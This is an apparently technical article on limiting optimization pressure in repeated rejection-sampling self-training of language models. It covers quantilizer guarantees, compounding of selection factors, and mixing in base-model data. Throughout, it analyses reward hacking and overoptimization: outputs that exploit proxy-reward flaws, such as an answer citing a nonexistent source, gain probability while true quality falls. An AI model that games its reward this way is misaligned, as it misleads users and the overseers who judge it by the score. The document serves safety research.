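# Limiting optimization in repeated reward-filtered self-training with KL penalties, data mixing, round limits and early stopping

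## The training loop and the guarantee it is measured against

In reward-filtered self-training, developers sample many outputs from a generative model, score them, and fine-tune the model on the best-scoring ones. Language model developers mostly call this rejection sampling. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as very common and poorly documented, and lists WebGPT, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless assistant and Llama 2 Chat among the projects that used it.

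Developers can repeat this process for as many rounds as they choose, using the fine-tuned model to generate each new batch of answers and the same score to filter it. The score usually comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Its predictions only approximate what the designers want, so the score is called a proxy reward. Mild selection on a proxy mostly picks out good answers, but harder selection increasingly picks out answers on which the proxy is wrong. Anyone running such a loop therefore needs a way to measure how hard it has selected so far. A clean measure comes from a 2015 proposal for quantilizers, AI systems designed to stop short of maximizing.

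### One round, with numbers

The base model is the model before any self-training, and p0 is its distribution over outputs for a given prompt. In a toy example with invented numbers, the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the base model can produce only ten answers.

| Answer | Probability under p0 | Proxy reward | Probability after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluent, cites a source that does not exist | 1% | 9.5 | 5% |
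| B: correct and thorough | 4% | 9.0 | 20% |
| C: correct, with a good analogy | 5% | 8.2 | 25% |
| D: correct but brief | 10% | 7.5 | 50% |
| E: correct but rambling | 15% | 6.4 | 0 |
| F: partly correct | 20% | 5.8 | 0 |
| G: vague | 15% | 4.9 | 0 |
| H: off the point | 12% | 3.7 | 0 |
| I: wrong | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| J: a refusal | 8% | 1.0 | 0 |

The developers start by sampling, say, 1,000 answers. About 10 of them will be A, 40 will be B, 50 will be C and 100 will be D, with the other 800 spread over the rest. They score every answer and keep the top fifth, so the keep fraction q is 0.2. That leaves 200 answers, which are exactly the ones from A to D. Then they fine-tune the model to make those 200 answers as likely as possible.

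If the model can represent any distribution and training finds the true optimum, the retrained model matches the distribution of its training samples, because that distribution makes the samples most likely. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) and *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) both treat retraining this way. Real fine-tuning only approximates this ideal, but assuming it makes the arithmetic exact. Ten of the 200 survivors are A, so A now has probability 5%. The mean proxy reward rises from 5.25 to 8.08.

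The selection factor, K, is the most by which one filtering step can multiply any output's probability. For a top-q filter, K is 1/q, because the survivors together had probability q and rescaling them to add up to 1 means dividing by q. Keeping the top fifth, for example, makes every survivor five times as likely. Another common filter is best-of-n, which draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its K is n, because an output with probability p appears among n draws with probability at most np.

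K describes a single step, whereas the ratio bound, W, is the largest factor by which the final model raises any output's probability above what p0 gave it. After one round of the toy loop, W is 5.

Much of the literature instead measures distance from the base model by KL divergence. The KL divergence of a new model from p0 is the average, over outputs drawn from the new model, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its probability under p0, measured in nats. In the toy case every surviving ratio is 5, so the KL divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. The KL divergence never exceeds ln W, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. It can be far smaller than ln W when a few outputs have become much more probable and the probabilities of the rest have hardly changed.

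### The quantilizer guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A q-quantilizer ranks the available actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution. Taylor suggested that this distribution could weight actions by how likely a human would be to take them. If the base distribution is p0 and the ranking uses proxy reward, one exactly fitted top-q round produces a q-quantilizer. Commenters on the post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggest building one today by sampling from a trusted language model to estimate the cutoff score, then rejecting outputs that fall below it. They offer best-of-n as an easier and nearly equivalent substitute.

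Now let c(x) be the cost of output x, meaning any harm at all, so long as it is never negative. The designers need not know what c is. For a final model p with ratio bound W, the expected cost satisfies

Σ p(x) c(x) ≤ Σ W p0(x) c(x) = W × Σ p0(x) c(x),

and since a single top-q step gives p(x) ≤ p0(x)/q for every x, a single step has W = 1/q.

The final model's expected cost is therefore at most W times the base model's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives an upper bound of 10 times the base distribution's expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

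In the toy case, suppose the invented source in answer A does damage equal to 20 points on the reward's scale, none of which is reflected in the score. The base model gives A one time in a hundred, so the expected damage is 0.2 points. After one round, the expected damage is 1.0 points, exactly five times as much.

The proof assumes only that the cost is never negative, so it also covers harms nobody has thought of. No smaller multiplier would work. For any model, if a cost falls only on the output whose probability grew by the factor W, the expected cost is exactly W times the base model's. Saying that no output became more than W times as likely is therefore equivalent to saying that no cost function's expected value grew by more than a factor of W. This is why W is a better measure of the loop than the reward it reached or its average distance from the base model.

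Taylor also proved that quantilizing earns the most proxy reward possible when no output may become more than W times as likely. Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford, restates the result in a blog post, *When to use quantilization*: the best rule gives the top-ranked outputs W times their base probability and everything else zero. In the toy case with W = 5, answer A can have at most 5% of the probability, B 20% and C 25%, and the best use of the remaining half is to give it to D. This yields a mean proxy reward of 8.08, the highest any rule with W = 5 can reach. A loop that ends at W = 50 with less proxy reward than a single 0.02-quantilizer has therefore taken on extra risk without earning extra reward.

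### Conditions, and where the guarantee disappears

The guarantee caps expected cost at a multiple of the base model's, so it is weaker when the base model's expected cost is higher. If the base model gives a ruinous answer once in 10,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer may give one once in 1,000.

Carey (2019) makes this precise in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* by splitting an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the system receives, and an implicit reward, which is whatever the explicit one leaves out. The base distribution is k-adequate if its average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention a failure in the instructions but should not keep committing it in the demonstrations. If the implicit reward is never positive, a q-quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected explicit reward minus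 k/q.

We can use that formula to check whether a round is worth running. In the toy case, k is 0.2 and one round raises the true value from 5.05 to 7.08. If the fake source did 100 points of harm instead of 20, k would be 1 and the round would lower the true value from 4.25 to 3.08. The bound would still hold, but running the round would be a mistake. The term k covers only harm that the score leaves out. If the score already deducts a harm, the filter selects against it, and counting that harm again in k makes the round look worse than it is.

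Carey then considers the case where the implicit reward can be positive, meaning that some actions are better than the score suggests. The result depends on how much better those actions are.

- If the hidden benefits have a iling, call it b, the quantilizer keeps a guarantee, minus a further b(1 − q)/q for benefits it may have filtered away. It also remains the best choice, as long as it stays within outputs to which the base distribution gives some probability. A rule that gives any probability to an output outside that set has no lower bound at all.
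- If hidden losses have a floor but hidden benefits have no ceiling, quantilizing is the wrong compromise. The best guarantee comes either from copying the base distribution or from maximizing the score outright, depending on the size of the floor and of k.
- If neither has a limit, only copying the base distribution exactly carries any guarantee.

The last of these results is the most damaging, and a simple example shows why it holds. Suppose answer D has a hidden harm of 1,000 points and answer I has a hidden benefit of 1,000. Each has probability 10% under p0, so the two cancel and the base model looks harmless on average. One round raises D to 50% and removes I, which gives an expected loss of 500. The harm and benefit could be any equal size, so the expected loss has no upper limit. Taylor raised a related worry, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high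 or very low expected utility.

In the blog post, Carey considers the unlimited case the apt model for a fully general, autonomous task, because even ordinary actions can have vast consequences. The more favorable case may hold for narrower tasks, but only if the designers have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations, the filter does not remove large unseen benefits, and a modest improvement on the base distribution is enough. These conditions plausibly hold for a language model answering bounded questions, but plausibly not for one running a company for a year.

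Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately bad scores: a car between two hills rewarded for being far to the right, a one-legged hopper rewarded for leaning forward, and a pinball player who could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever. Humans supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations respectively, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the top-scoring ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, the 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better in the hopper task, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offers a guarantee. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which overstates the results. Carey also notes that the learner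 has only samples from the base distribution and fits the filtered distribution only approximately. Both sources of error are present in any self-training loop.

Taylor also warns about repeated games, in which the same quantilizer makes many decisions. Suppose a system picks two numbers between 0 and 1, drawing each separately from the top eighth. Harm that needs *both* numbers to be high is then 64 times as likely as if they were drawn from the full range, not 8 times. In Taylor's more extreme example, a program decides every minute whether to buy or sell a share, and another computer records the decisions as bits and runs the resulting file after a million of them. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under a coin flip, but the whole sequence, which could encode dangerous software, can be 2 to the power of 1,000,000 times as likely. If harms simply add up across decisions, the factor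 for a single decision also applies to the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilization for sequential decisions under an assumption of that kind. For a language model, a bound on single answers therefore does not cover harm that only a combination of answers can do.

### Why the loop needs a limit

After the single round described so far, the developers run the same top-fifth filter on the toy model twice more, keeping the 20-point penalty for the fake source.

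| Rounds | Share of answer A | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.25 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 5% | 8.08 | 7.08 |
| 2 | 25% | 9.13 | 4.13 |
| 3 | 100% | 9.50 | −10.50 |

In round two, the top fifth consists of all the A answers and most of the B answers. By round three, it contains only A answers, and W has reached 100. The proxy reward rises every round, but the true value rises once and then collapses. Researchers call the stage where the proxy still improves while true quality falls overoptimization.

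Ferbach and colleagues prove that this drift is general. They study a softer filter than a hard cutoff: draw n candidates from the current model, pick one at random with odds proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, and retrain on the picks alone. (The selection factor is again at most n.) Write R for the highest reward the base model can reach. They show that the average of e^r rises every round by at least

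(n − 1)/n × Var(e^r) / e^R,

where Var is the variance under the current model. So the loop gains reward in proportion to how much the rewards of its outputs still differ, and it stops gaining only when they no longer differ. A distribution is a resting point of the loop if and only if all its outputs have the same reward.

The filter depends only on reward, so outputs with equal reward keep their relative proportions from round to round. If the base model gives the top reward level some positive probability, the loop converges to the base distribution restricted to that level. In the limit, W is one divided by the base model's probability of reaching that level. If the top level consists of outputs that exploit a reward flaw, and the base model produces them once in a billion answers, W approaches a billion and the guarantee becomes worthless. A fixed pass/fail filter, fitted exactly, avoids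 this because every output already passes after the first round. The concern is therefore with filters that keep selecting among the surviving outputs.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on images. They started with a generative model pretrained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. The reward was the probability that a separate classifier gave to the class "airplane", multiplied by 5. Over ten rounds of retraining, the reward rose steadily and airplanes crowded out the other nine classes. This was a fair demonstration of the mechanism but not of a flawed proxy, since the reward was meant to favor airplanes.

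In a variant of the experiment that comes closer to the worrying case, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top-ranked class, with no class favored on purpose. The class proportions still grew more and more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar curves. In both versions, precision, which roughly measures how realistic the individual images are, went up, so someone checking images one at a time would have seen improvement.

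Later work examines how much of this depends on using a single fixed reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) lets preferences fluctuate between the people doing the selecting, and recovers the limit of Ferbach and colleagues when the fluctuations vanish. Falahati and colleagues switch at random between two different rewards. They prove that if the outputs that do best on one reward do poorly on the other, the model settles into a mixture of both high-reward regions instead of collapsing onto one. This preserves variety but does not limit selection. Under their assumptions, the probability of everything outside the two regions still shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, so W still ends up enormous if the base model rarely produced anything in either region.

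## Setting a total limit and dividing it among rounds

Each round can multiply an output's probability again, so the selection factors of successive rounds multiply. Write p_t for the model after round t and K_t for that round's selection factor. For any output x,

p_T(x)/p0(x) = p_1(x)/p0(x) × p_2(x)/p_1(x) × … × p_T(x)/p_(T−1)(x) ≤ K_1 × K_2 × … × K_T.

W is therefore at most the product of the selection factors, whatever filter the developers use. When the filter selects by rank, W equals that product or comes very close to it.

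### How rank selection compounds

The argument for a top-q filter is derived here, not taken from a paper. Suppose all the outputs the base model can give for one prompt are lined up by proxy reward, each taking up a length equal to its probability. A top-q round keeps only the top q of the line. Exact fitting then stretches that piece back to full length without changing the order or relative lengths. The next round keeps the top q of the stretched piece, which is the top q² of the original line. After T rounds, the model is the base distribution restricted to its top q^T, which is what a single q^T-quantilizer gives.

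So W = (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1, W is 10 after one round, 100 after two and 1,000 after three. The toy loop kept a fifth each round, so q was 0.2 and the formula gives 125 after three rounds. The loop stopped at 100 because answer A started at 1% and no probability can exceed 1. A long answer from a real language model usually starts with such a tiny probability that this limit doesn't matter.

Best-of-n compounds in the same way. If each of n candidates is already the best of n base-model draws, the best of them is the best of n² draws. T rounds of best-of-n therefore equal one round of best-of-n^T, and five rounds of best-of-4, which sounds gentle, equal best-of-1,024. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, build a training method on this identity. The method teaches a model to produce best-of-n answers directly, so that users do not pay for n samples every time. They also give the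 exact best-of-n distribution:

p_n(x) = p0(x) × P≤(x)^(n−1) × Σ [P<(x)/P≤(x)]^(i−1), summed over i = 1 to n.

Here P<(x) is the chance that a base-model output scores below x, and P≤(x) is the chance that it scores no higher than x. Only rare outputs near the top of the ranking gain nearly the full factor of n. In the toy case, best-of-5 makes answer A 4.90 times as likely, B 4.43 times, D 2.63 times, and E slightly more likely. The mean proxy reward is 7.54, compared with 8.08 for the top-fifth filter. Best-of-5 selects less strongly on average than that filter, but it offers almost no extra protection against harmful outputs at the very top of the ranking.

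KL divergence does not add up so neatly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026)

 gives an upper limit of ln n − (n−1)/n nats for best-of-n, and this is nearly exact when individual outputs are rare. By that paper's formula, one round of best-of-4 moves the model 0.64 nats and best-of-1,024 moves it 5.93. A developer who measured each of five rounds against the model before it and added the results would get 3.18 nats, little more than half the true distance from the base model. The logarithms of the selection factors do add up: five times ln 4 is ln 1,024.

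All of this assumes that the reward stays the same and that the filter ranks answers within each prompt. If the developers instead pool the answers to all prompts in a batch and keep the top tenth, they may keep only one answer in 1,000 for a prompt where almost every answer scores badly. K is then 1,000 for that prompt instead of 10.

### Working backward from W

The compounding rule suggests that developers first choose W, the largest multiple of the base model's expected harm they can accept, and then the number of rounds, T. These two values determine the keep fraction, q = W^(−1/T).

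| Total W | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A mild loop of three rounds therefore discards only a little more than half of its samples each time. The fractions are rounded, and anyone close to the limit should round them up.

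Three rounds at 0.46 take the toy model to a mean proxy reward of 8.65 and a mean true value of 6.65, whereas three rounds at 0.2 take the mean true value to −10.50. The milder loop still goes slightly too far, since its true value peaks at 7.03 after the second round. But the expected damage from the fake source is 2.0 points, exactly ten times the base model's, and the designers could have known this ceiling in advance.

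The rounds need not be equal. Keep fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 also multiply to 0.1. Small totals are harder to match with best-of-n because n is a whole number. Three rounds of best-of-2 give 8, and three of best-of-3 give 27. If the filter is a cutoff score, the keep fraction changes from round to round, so the developers have to record the share of answers that passed for each prompt and multiply those shares.

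A cap on the number of rounds guarantees little by itself. Three rounds of best-of-100 equal best-of-1,000,000, while ten rounds that each keep the top 80% give a W of only 9.3. Limiting each round without capping the number of rounds also fails, but more slowly. Twenty exact rounds of best-of-2 equal best-of-1,048,576. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating best-of-n endlessly, with any n of 2 or more and no pull back toward the base model, ends in maximization, like the softer filter of Ferbach and colleagues.

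Sessa and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open Gemma 1.1 models with a version of their iterated method that uses best-of-2 and a continuously updated reference model. They consider it an advantage that the method doesn't require choosing the total n in advance, but for someone who wants a worst-case bound, the lack of a set total is its main flaw.

### What a loop gains over a single step

A single quantilizer achieves the highest possible proxy reward at a given W, so an exactly fitted loop cannot do better. A top-q loop does equally well, and a best-of-n loop does slightly worse.

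In experiments, too, splitting the selection among rounds loses little reward for a given KL divergence. Sessa and colleagues trained a T5 model to summarize news articles, with a second T5 model scoring whether the summary followed from the article. They compared single-step training toward best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 with iterated training at n = 2 and n = 4, which updated the reference model every 1,000 steps. Reward leveled off in the single-step runs, soonest for the smallest n, and kept climbing in the iterated runs. But at the same KL divergence from the starting model, all the runs had essentially the same reward. The method combines fine-tuning on the best sample with a reinforcement learning term, so the experiment only approximately tests plain filtered fine-tuning.

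The main reason to use several rounds is to draw fewer samples. Collecting 10,000 training examples at W = 1,024 in one step requires about 10 million answers. Five rounds of best-of-4 require only 4 answers per kept output, or 200,000 in all if every round keeps 10,000. Reliability engineers use the same approach to estimate tiny failure probabilities, writing each as a product of larger conditional probabilities. Using a smaller n in each round also has a statistical benefit. Sessa and colleagues point out that when n is large, small errors in estimating an output's rank cause large errors in the target distribution.

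Dividing the limit among several rounds saves much less sampling when the total limit W is small. With equal rounds, the number of draws per final training example is T × W^(1/T), which is lowest when T is near ln W and each round keeps about 37%. At W = 10, one round takes 10 draws per example, two take 6.3 and three take 6.5. Reducing sampling by about a third may not justify even one extra fine-tuning run, so a loop may be unnecessary if W will stay at 10.

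These figures also assume that every round keeps the same number of examples, which may be a poor plan. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) study how to divide a fixed budget among rounds when a verifier keeps each sample with probability equal to its reward. They prove that if the number of kept samples is constant, sampling noise persists and the final reward stays below the optimum by at least a fixed margin with probability at least 1/4. Increasing the number each round removes this barrier, and growing schedules beat constant ones in their experiments on image denoising and mathematics. They reason that later updates correct most of the error from an early round, but no update follows the last round to correct its error. This applies only partly to a capped loop, which is not meant to reach the optimum. Later rounds also cannot correct every early error, because if a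 good answer is missing from an early sample by chance, a model fitted exactly to that sample never produces it again.

The other possible gain is finding good outputs that the base model rarely produces. An answer that the base model gives once in 1,000 tries has about a 3% chance of appearing in 32 samples. A model that has trained on its successes on other problems may find it more often. *HexIt* (2026) trains a network to cut solid shapes into six-sided blocks. It uses expert iteration, a loop of this kind in which a model trains on successes found by the model itself or by a search procedure. On the hardest set of 193 shapes, *HexIt* reports that the number never solved in 60 samples fell from 133 to 103.5, averaged over two runs. The chance that at least one of 20 samples succeeded rose from 0.203 to 0.355. *BFS-Prover* (2025), a system that searches for formal mathematical proofs,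 found longer proofs on average as its rounds went on.

This gain comes from generalization, which the idealized loop leaves out. But if training on some good answers makes unseen good answers more likely, training on some answers that exploit a flaw in the reward can make other exploits more likely. The product of the selection factors does not account for this effect.

### How many rounds have helped

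The standard early example is ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues ran on Google's PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). In each round, they sampled 32 solutions per problem for MATH (competition mathematics) and 64 for APPS (programming). They then fine-tuned on at most ten solutions per problem, using only those that reached the right answer or passed the tests.

On MATH, accuracy kept rising over several rounds, though most of the gain came in the first. On APPS, the second round lowered accuracy, and further rounds also lowered it on HumanEval, a separate coding test. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily throughout. The suspected cause is overfitting, since APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH. A single large round on MATH, with three times as many samples, scored 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9%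 after three.

ReST-EM fine-tunes the original base model afresh in every round. In an exactly fitted loop, this has no effect on W, because the training data come from the latest model and already reflect all the earlier selection. W stays bounded in ReST-EM because its filter is pass/fail. If the base model solves a problem once in 32 tries, W for that problem is 32 after the first round and stays at 32. The improvement in rounds two and three must therefore come from generalization and new coverage, or from the first round's imperfect fit.

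Two more recent papers report results for each round. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) reran ReST-EM on three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, drawing ten samples per question in each round and mixing back in a small set of worked solutions from a stronger model. They also ran STaR, an older method that takes only the most likely solution to each question. *OProver* (2026) trains models to write formal proofs and adds verified proofs and repaired attempts to the next round's training data. The scores below for ReST-EM and STaR are average accuracy over medical and grade-school mathematics questions, and those for OProver are the percentage of problems solved within 32 attempts on a standard test.

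| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM (Zhong and colleagues) | 62.45 | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 |
| STaR (Zhong and colleagues) | 62.45 | 64.31 | 65.06 | 64.82 |
| 8-billion-parameter prover (*OProver*) | 79.5 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| 32-billion-parameter prover (*OProver*) | 84.7 | 88.1 | 93.3 | not run |

Zhong and colleagues also repeated the comparison with one large round. Thirty samples per question in a single round gave a score of 67.42, barely better than one ordinary round and 2.3 points below three rounds. Two independent experiments have therefore found a benefit from looping that extra sampling does not provide. When Zhong and colleagues extended the smallest model's run on the medical questions to five rounds, the scores for both ReST-EM and STaR rose and then fell.

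Other recent loops mostly follow the same curve. *OptProver* (2026) reports its largest gain in the first round and smaller ones afterward. *ImProver 2* (2026), which rewrites existing proofs to make them shorter or better organized, got most of its improvement in two or three rounds, after which results leveled off or fell. It trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, so it is not a pure filter. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a better model gets more of its samples accepted, which gives the next round more data and sustains the improvement, and that the same feedback also explains why the improvement eventually saturates.

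Loops with a formal proof checker can run much longer. *MPS-Prover* (2025) ran 26 rounds and collected more than 30,000 proven theorems. Such a checker accepts only valid proofs, so few flawed outputs can pass and heavy selection is much less dangerous. Using the same number of rounds would be a mistake in a loop filtered by a learned reward model.

The example closest to a learned proxy is the shopping assistant in *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Another language model, Prometheus, graded the assistant's transcripts, and the developers trained the assistant on those with the top grade. The first round raised the number of top-graded transcripts by 55% for fashion and 43% for furniture, and later rounds added less. The average grade rose from 2.77 to 3.67 over five rounds, and the developers stopped there because a sixth round did worse. But Prometheus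 both filtered the training data and graded the results, so these figures measure proxy reward and could have kept rising while true quality fell.

A single test can miss a large decline in performance on other tasks. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics for three rounds, using a method that learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions. Its mathematics score barely changed after the first round, going from 91.43 to 91.95 to 91.87, but its score on the medical questions, which it had not trained on, fell from 52.63 to 48.39 to 41.32.

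In most of these experiments, most of the benefit came from the first two or three rounds, so a small T is a sensible default when dividing W among rounds. Held-out measurements can be used to stop the run early, but they should not be used to extend it past W.

### Evidence from loops that retrain the reward model

The most careful study of overoptimization across rounds examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than reward-filtered self-training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four iterations on a language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges and supplied the "gold" score, which stood for true quality. In each iteration they collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a fresh proxy reward model of 70 million parameters (160 million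 in some runs), and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

In the first iteration, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth iteration, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at that distance. The proxy and gold scores drew closer with each iteration, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and every design tested still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best.

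Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in each iteration was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous iteration's endpoint accumulated KL divergence and did not recover after overoptimizing in the second iteration. Their mean gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. This is consistent with the point about ReST-EM, because in PPO the earlier selection affects a restarted policy only through the new reward model, whereas filtered fine-tuning trains directly on the latest model's outputs.

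This evidence is indirect for reward-filtered self-training, and it is probably too optimistic. Fresh preferences let the new reward model learn about the flaws that the last policy exploited, whereas a loop with a fixed reward selects for the same flaws every round. The scale is also very different. KL divergence never exceeds ln W, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point has a W of at least e^200, or about 10^87. A loop held to W = 10 cannot move more than 2.3 nats. The results from Wolf and colleagues are therefore much more informative about loops without a limit than about loops with a small budget, for which they provide very little evidence.

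## Mixing base-model or human data into every round

Developers who limit the product of the selection factors must eventually stop the loop. To keep it running, they can instead weaken each round by adding unfiltered data to the answers that pass the filter. The base share, α, is the fraction of a round's training data that comes unfiltered from the base model or from people. A large enough base share stops W from growing, but for most filters it must be well over half of the data.

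### The recursion and its threshold

Suppose the unfiltered data come from the base model and each round fits its data exactly. The next model then gives output x the probability

p_(t+1)(x) = α p0(x) + (1 − α) × (probability of x after filtering).

Filtering can raise the probability of x to at most K × p_t(x), and p_t(x) is at most W_t × p0(x). Dividing everything by p0(x) gives

W_(t+1) ≤ α + (1 − α) × K × W_t, starting from W_0 = 1.

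The long-run behavior depends on the growth factor g = (1 − α)K. If g is below 1, which requires a base share above (K − 1)/K, W always stays below α/(1 − g). With best-of-4 (K = 4) and a base share of 80% (α = 0.8), g is 0.8 and W stays below 4. It is at most 1.6 after one round, 2.08 after two and 2.46 after three. If g is exactly 1, the bound rises by α every round. If g is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, though more slowly than it would without mixing.

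Ferbach and colleagues prove the same bound in different notation. They write λ for the ratio of filtered to unfiltered data, so λ = (1 − α)/α. Their Theorem 2.4 covers the softer filter, with K candidates. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence of the model from the reference distribution never exceeds

−ln(1 − λ(K − 1)).

Substituting for λ turns this into ln[α/(1 − g)], the logarithm of the ceiling on W. The theorem bounds only KL divergence, but Ferbach and colleagues prove it by first bounding the probability ratio of every output. Their proof therefore gives a quantilizer-style worst-case guarantee, which is stronger than the theorem's KL bound.

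Developers who want the ceiling to equal the bound of a single filtering step can set α/(1 − g) equal to K and solve for α, which gives K/(K + 1). That is 80% for best-of-4 and about 91% for a top-tenth filter, or K base-model answers for every answer kept. A filter with selection factor K typically examines K candidates for each one it keeps, so this amounts to adding as many unfiltered base-model answers as the round sampled in total, which is 1,000 a round in the toy loop.

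| Filter | K | Base share at the threshold | Base share for W ≤ K | Base share for W ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 50.3% |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 75% | 80% | 75.2% |
| Top fifth | 5 | 80% | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Top tenth | 10 | 90% | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| Top hundredth | 100 | 99% | 99.01% | 99.01% |

The last two columns, rounded up, show little room for error. With a top-tenth filter, a base share of 91% limits W to 9.1, a share of 90.1% limits it to 90.1, and a share of 90% doesn't limit it. Anyone who relies on mixing with a strong filter therefore has to control the base share to a fraction of a percentage point. Milder filters tolerate larger errors in the share, which is another reason to prefer them in a loop with no fixed end.

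### What a mixed loop gains in reward

Ferbach and colleagues also show that mixing leaves some improvement in place. Their Theorem 2.3 states that after any number of rounds, the average of e^r is above the base model's average by at least

α²(1 − α) × (n − 1)/n × Var(e^r)/e^R,

where the variance is now the base model's, and n and R are again the number of candidates and the highest reward the base model can reach. (They write the first factor as λ/(1 + λ)³.) A first round without mixing guarantees the same expression without the factor α²(1 − α), which is never more than 4/27, or about 15%. In the long run the guaranteed factor improves to α(1 − α), or 16% at a base share of 80%. These are floors, and the true gain may be larger. The theorem holds for any base share, including shares too small to cap W, so a rise in reward is no sign that the cap is working.

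In the toy model, capping W through mixing yields much less proxy reward than a single unmixed round with the same cap. With the top-fifth filter, W has a ceiling of 5 both for a loop with a base share of 5/6 and for one unmixed round. Run indefinitely, the mixed loop settles at a mean proxy reward of 5.90, while the single round reaches 8.08. Both give answer A, which has the invented source, a probability of 5%, so the expected damage is the same. The mixed loop's mean true value rises from 5.05 to 5.39 after its first round, then falls to 4.90, which is lower than before training.

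This happens because the filter keeps selecting the same few outputs. In the limit, the top fifth of the mixed model's answers contains only A and B. One sixth of each round's data therefore goes to those two, while the good answers C and D end up less likely than they were under p0. The loop uses the whole allowance of W on the highest-ranked answers and gets less than a quarter of the reward gain possible with that allowance. Mixing therefore makes sense only when the loop has to keep running for some other reason, such as new prompts arriving steadily.

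### Below the threshold

A mix of half base data and half filtered data still gives a growth factor of 5 when the filter keeps the top tenth of outputs. Suppose a small set of outputs exploits a flaw in the reward and scores above everything else, and the base model produces one of them once in a million answers. The following figures are an original calculation for that case.

| Round | Share of output in the top-scoring set |
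|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.00055% |
| 3 | 0.014% |
| 5 | 0.35% |
| 7 | 8.8% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 9 and after | 50% |

The set's share grows about fivefold each round until every answer in the top tenth, and so every answer that passes the filter, comes from the set. After that, only the base data keep its share below 100%. W ends at about 500,000. Without mixing, the share would have reached 100% by round six, so making half the training data base data delays the failure by about three rounds and halves its final size.

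Mixing protects ordinary behavior at any base share. Since p_(t+1)(x) is at least α p0(x), no output can fall below a fraction α of its original probability, and the probability of any set of outputs can change by at most 1 − α. In the example, the model still gives every kind of normal answer at least half as often as before. A developer who tests the model's ordinary abilities or measures the variety of its outputs may find little wrong. But this lower bound on common outputs doesn't provide the upper bound on rare ones that the cost guarantee needs.

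A base share below the threshold can still be useful if developers also cap the number of rounds. With half base data, three rounds of best-of-4 give a W of at most 11.5, compared with 64 without mixing. The recursion gives the bound for any planned number of rounds, even without a permanent ceiling.

### Accumulating past data

Instead of replacing the training set each round, developers can keep everything and add to it. Suppose they begin with one unfiltered batch from the base model and add one filtered batch of equal size per round, then fit the model to the whole collection. The oldest data have passed through no filter and the next batch through only one, so the average is milder than the newest batch. The same reasoning as before, worked out here for accumulation, gives

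W_t ≤ W_(t−1) × (t + K)/(t + 1).

For five rounds of best-of-4, the bound is 5/2 × 6/3 × 7/4 × 8/5 × 9/6 = 21, compared with 1,024 under replacement. It grows roughly in proportion to t^(K−1), which is polynomial instead of exponential but still without limit.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Filtered data only | Half base data | All past data | 80% base data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
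| 3 | 64 | 11.5 | 8.75 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 47.5 | 21 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,535.5 | 91 | 3.7 |
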